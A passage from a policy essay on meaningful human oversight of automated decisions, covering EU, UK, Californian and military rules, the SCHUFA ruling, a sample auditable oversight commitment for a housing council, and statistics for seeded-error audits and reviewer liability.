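The standards are still drafts. DIN, the German standards body, published the European draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. The draft has sections on reaction times, overload, tests for automation bias, and cases where no person could intervene in time. If the final version keeps them, compliance with Article 14 will be much easier to test. But DIN describes the standard as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market, so it may help deployers less. An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance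 to organisations of every type.

The Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems are high-risk. Guidance on the duties themselves was still to follow, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, had already issued its own practical guide to Article 14 in December 2025.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

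Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

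The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add the token human step that Green warned about. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that evasion harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal the factors behind it or their weights. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

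The court ruled that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise neither company would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. The ruling depends on this factual finding (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A regulator could test for the same pattern elsewhere by counting how often the final decision departs from the score. However, the ruling set no percentage, and the count would be the same for a bank that follows a good score for good reasons and one that follows it blindly.

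The wording of Article 22 may change. The Commission has proposed amending it, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* says an early compromise draft among member states dropped the proposal. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to settle the final text with the European Parliament.

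### Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how much the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations that say which kinds of involvement qualify. A tester could check whether the reviewer opened the file or ever changed a result, but can't yet say how much of either is enough.

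California's privacy regulator wrote a more useful definition. Its rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A business falls outside them only if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An auditor can check all three conditions, and doctors who sign fifty denials in ten seconds would fail the second because they would not have had time to analyse the output.

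The Californian definition covers competence, information and authority, but sets no minimum review time and doesn't protect a reviewer who disagrees. A business could formally meet it and still give each reviewer 300 cases a day.

### Human judgment in war

The US military's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Investigators with access could check the test results and signed approvals. But the directive leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation and doesn't require a person to approve every target. It applies to weapons, so software that only suggests targets may fall outside it.

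An even looser commitment came from the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, Voice of America, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

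Without a text, nobody can say what would break the agreement. A human is "involved" whether an officer approves each strike or approves the software once and never looks at a target. The two governments did better in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement named one decision, and the White House published it, but it still gave neither side a way to check the other.

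Rivals may need vague wording to agree at all, and neither army will readily show the other its targeting software. The Shenzhen understanding could still lead to a firmer commitment if officials publish a text that names even one decision, such as the choice of a target, and the rank of the person who must make it.

### Rewriting the sentence

Suppose the housing council's website says, "A human reviews all significant decisions." A version that outsiders could check might read:

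| Part | Commitment | Evidence that the council broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | A caseworker decides before the council refuses, reduces or ends a benefit, or awards less than the tenant asked for | A refusal letter older than the caseworker's decision |
| Reviewer | The caseworker has passed the benefits course and practised on cases the system got wrong | A decision by somebody who hasn't |
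| Information | The caseworker opens the application, the income records and the tenant's messages, and records a view before seeing the system's answer | A log with unopened documents |
| Time | Nobody receives more than nine of these cases a day | The daily totals |
| Powers | The caseworker can pay, refuse or phone the tenant without a manager's permission, and no target penalises disagreement with the system | A manager's instruction or a staff appraisal |
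| Stop rule | Staff check 100 automatic payments a week. If five or more are wrong by over £5 a week, or the check doesn't happen, automatic decisions stop until the director of housing restarts them in writing | A bad or missing check with no stop |
| Test | Every quarter an outside auditor places 100 known errors among the caseworkers' cases, and the council publishes the result. If they catch fewer than 60, a second caseworker decides each refusal separately until they pass | A missing result, or a failure with no second caseworker |

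The council should work out how many caseworkers it needs before it publishes this commitment. If 310 of its 770 weekly applications go to caseworkers, and each can decide 45 a week, it needs seven at work every week, so probably eight or nine on the payroll. Five could decide only 225, so the council would break its promise in the first week.

The stop rule also needs a calculation of how often it would stop the system by chance and how soon it would respond to a real fault. If 1% of automatic payments are normally wrong, the rule would stop the system by chance about once every five years. If a fault raised the error rate to 5%, the weekly check would stop the system after about two weeks on average.

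Lawyers may advise against so much detail because a tenant could quote it in court. That risk is real, but vague promises lead to lawsuits too, as Cigna found. Fraud is a better reason to withhold some details. If the council publishes the exact signs that make it suspect an application, dishonest applicants will avoid them. The council can give those signs to the auditor and publish the rest.

Most tenants won't read a table, so the form itself can include a phone number and the sentence "A trained caseworker decides before we refuse or cut your benefit."

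### Measures that mislead alone

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, c the reviewers' catch rate, and w the share of right answers that they wrongly override. Then:

override rate = pc + (1 − p)w

Very different teams can have the same override rate:

| System's answers that are wrong | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions left per 1,000 |
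|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | None | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | One in five | None | 2% | 80 |
| 2% | None | About 2% | 2% | 40 |

A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, which is a good reason to test the officers with seeded cases.

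The other measures have their own weaknesses:

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded cases | Easy test errors raise it, and so does rejecting everything | Right answers overturned, and results by type of error |
| Time per case | Nine cases at one minute and one at 51 average six minutes | The full spread of times, and the documents opened |
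| Backlog | It shrinks when reviewers rush or the system escalates less | Catch rate, and any change to the threshold |
| Time to stop in a drill | Staff who expect the drill react faster, and the clock may start only when somebody gives the order | An unannounced drill, timed from the first warning sign |
| Outcomes of appeals | Few appeals may mean that people don't know how to appeal | A random check of decisions that nobody challenged |

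Even clear appeals data can be reported in two ways. If 50 of 1,000 refused tenants appeal and 25 win, the council can report that it overturned 2.5% of refusals, while a tenants' group can report that half of all appeals succeeded. Both figures are accurate, but neither shows whether the council was right to refuse the 950 tenants who didn't appeal.

Time per case is better evidence that review failed than that it worked. An average of 1.2 seconds shows that reviewers aren't reading the medical files, because nobody can read one that fast. An average of ten minutes shows only that the files were on the screen for that long, whether or not anyone read them.

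### An audit with 100 seeded errors

Suppose the auditor places 100 known errors in the caseworkers' queue and they catch 60. The catch rate is 60%, but another 100 errors would probably have given a somewhat different result. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, with r as the measured rate and n as the number of errors, is:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

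The true catch rate could therefore plausibly be between about 50% and 70%. Suppose the system gives caseworkers about 800 wrong recommendations a year. At a 60% catch rate, they would let about 320 through, and across the plausible range they would let through between about 240 and 400.

The council's pass mark of 60 allows for this uncertainty. A team that really catches only half of all errors would reach 60 less than 3% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the team catches more than half. However, a team with a true rate of 60% would fail almost half of its audits. Pooling four quarters with the same result, 240 of 400, would narrow the interval to between 55% and 65%.

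The mix of seeded errors can affect the catch rate more than chance does. Suppose 60 of 100 seeded errors were obvious, such as a missing payslip, and caseworkers caught 48 of them. The other 40 were subtle, such as a gift counted as income, and caseworkers caught 12, for a total of 60. If the auditor had planted 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, the same team's expected total would be 70. A council that chose its own test cases could therefore improve its score without improving its reviews, so the auditor should choose them and publish separate catch rates for obvious and subtle errors.

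The test also doesn't measure errors that aren't visible in the file, because a caseworker can't phone the invented tenant in a seeded case. The auditor could look for some of these errors by reopening 30 real refusals and calling the tenants.

Auditors can get too close to the people they audit. The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux (2023) to build distrust into oversight, which includes term limits or rotation for auditors and publishing the results of tests of how well the overseers perform.

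### Fixed rules or results

Lawmakers could set legal limits, such as the council's nine cases a day, and a minimum time for each review. They could instead require a result, such as reviewers catching a certain share of errors, and let each deployer decide how to achieve it.

An outside inspector can check fixed rules before anyone is harmed, using only a staff list and a count of cases. A reviewer whose manager wants more speed can also point to a legal cap. But the right number differs from task to task, and people may wait out a minimum review time without reading. Fixed rules could also keep people on work where an automated check catches far more errors, as one did in Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands.

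A duty to achieve results avoids those problems and rewards a deployer that finds a better method, but it is harder to enforce. Somebody has to know the right answers, which is difficult for questions such as whether a tenant's hardship is severe enough. A clinic that reviews 200 cases a year can't plant 100 errors among them as a test. And if the regulator waits for real harm before measuring results, enforcement comes too late for the people harmed.

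Airport security combines both approaches, protecting screeners' attention and measuring it. Under EU rules, staff who screen baggage by X-ray should not normally view a steady flow of images for more than 20 minutes without a break. The EDPS explains that airports also use software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons at unpredictable moments and tells screeners straight away whether they spotted them.

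That combination would suit most high-stakes review of AI systems. The law could fix a few conditions that hardly depend on the task, such as access to the evidence, a published caseload and no penalty for overrides. Deployers would set their own caseload limits and have to use seeded cases to show that reviewers perform well at those limits. Regulators could pool results from small deployers that use the same system. If an automated check did better on the same cases, counting false alarms, the deployer could use it instead, except where people have a right to a human decision.

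### Who should be liable

The AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, and none directly on the reviewer. Holding reviewers personally liable for mistakes would mostly punish them for conditions their employer chose, because a caseworker can't hire colleagues, change the screen or reject the software. Some people favor personal liability because it may make reviewers read more carefully, but it might also make them refuse every doubtful claim to protect themselves.

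The deployer is a better default, because it decides how many cases each person gets and whether to use the system at all. The deployer should compensate the tenant first, then recover the money from the provider if the software was defective or the instructions were wrong. The tenant shouldn't have to find out which company caused the error, a problem the SCHUFA judges also saw. The reviewer would be personally liable only for deliberate or reckless misconduct, such as approving files unread when there was time to read them.

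Deployers can object that they can't see inside a system they bought, and that a small deployer could go bankrupt before it recovered anything from a large provider. Insurance and clear contracts would help, as would making the provider directly liable for faults that no deployer could have detected.

A new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that come on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim from its maker for injuries, damaged property or destroyed data without proving negligence. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a tenant who wrongly lost £600 in benefit would still have to claim from the council.
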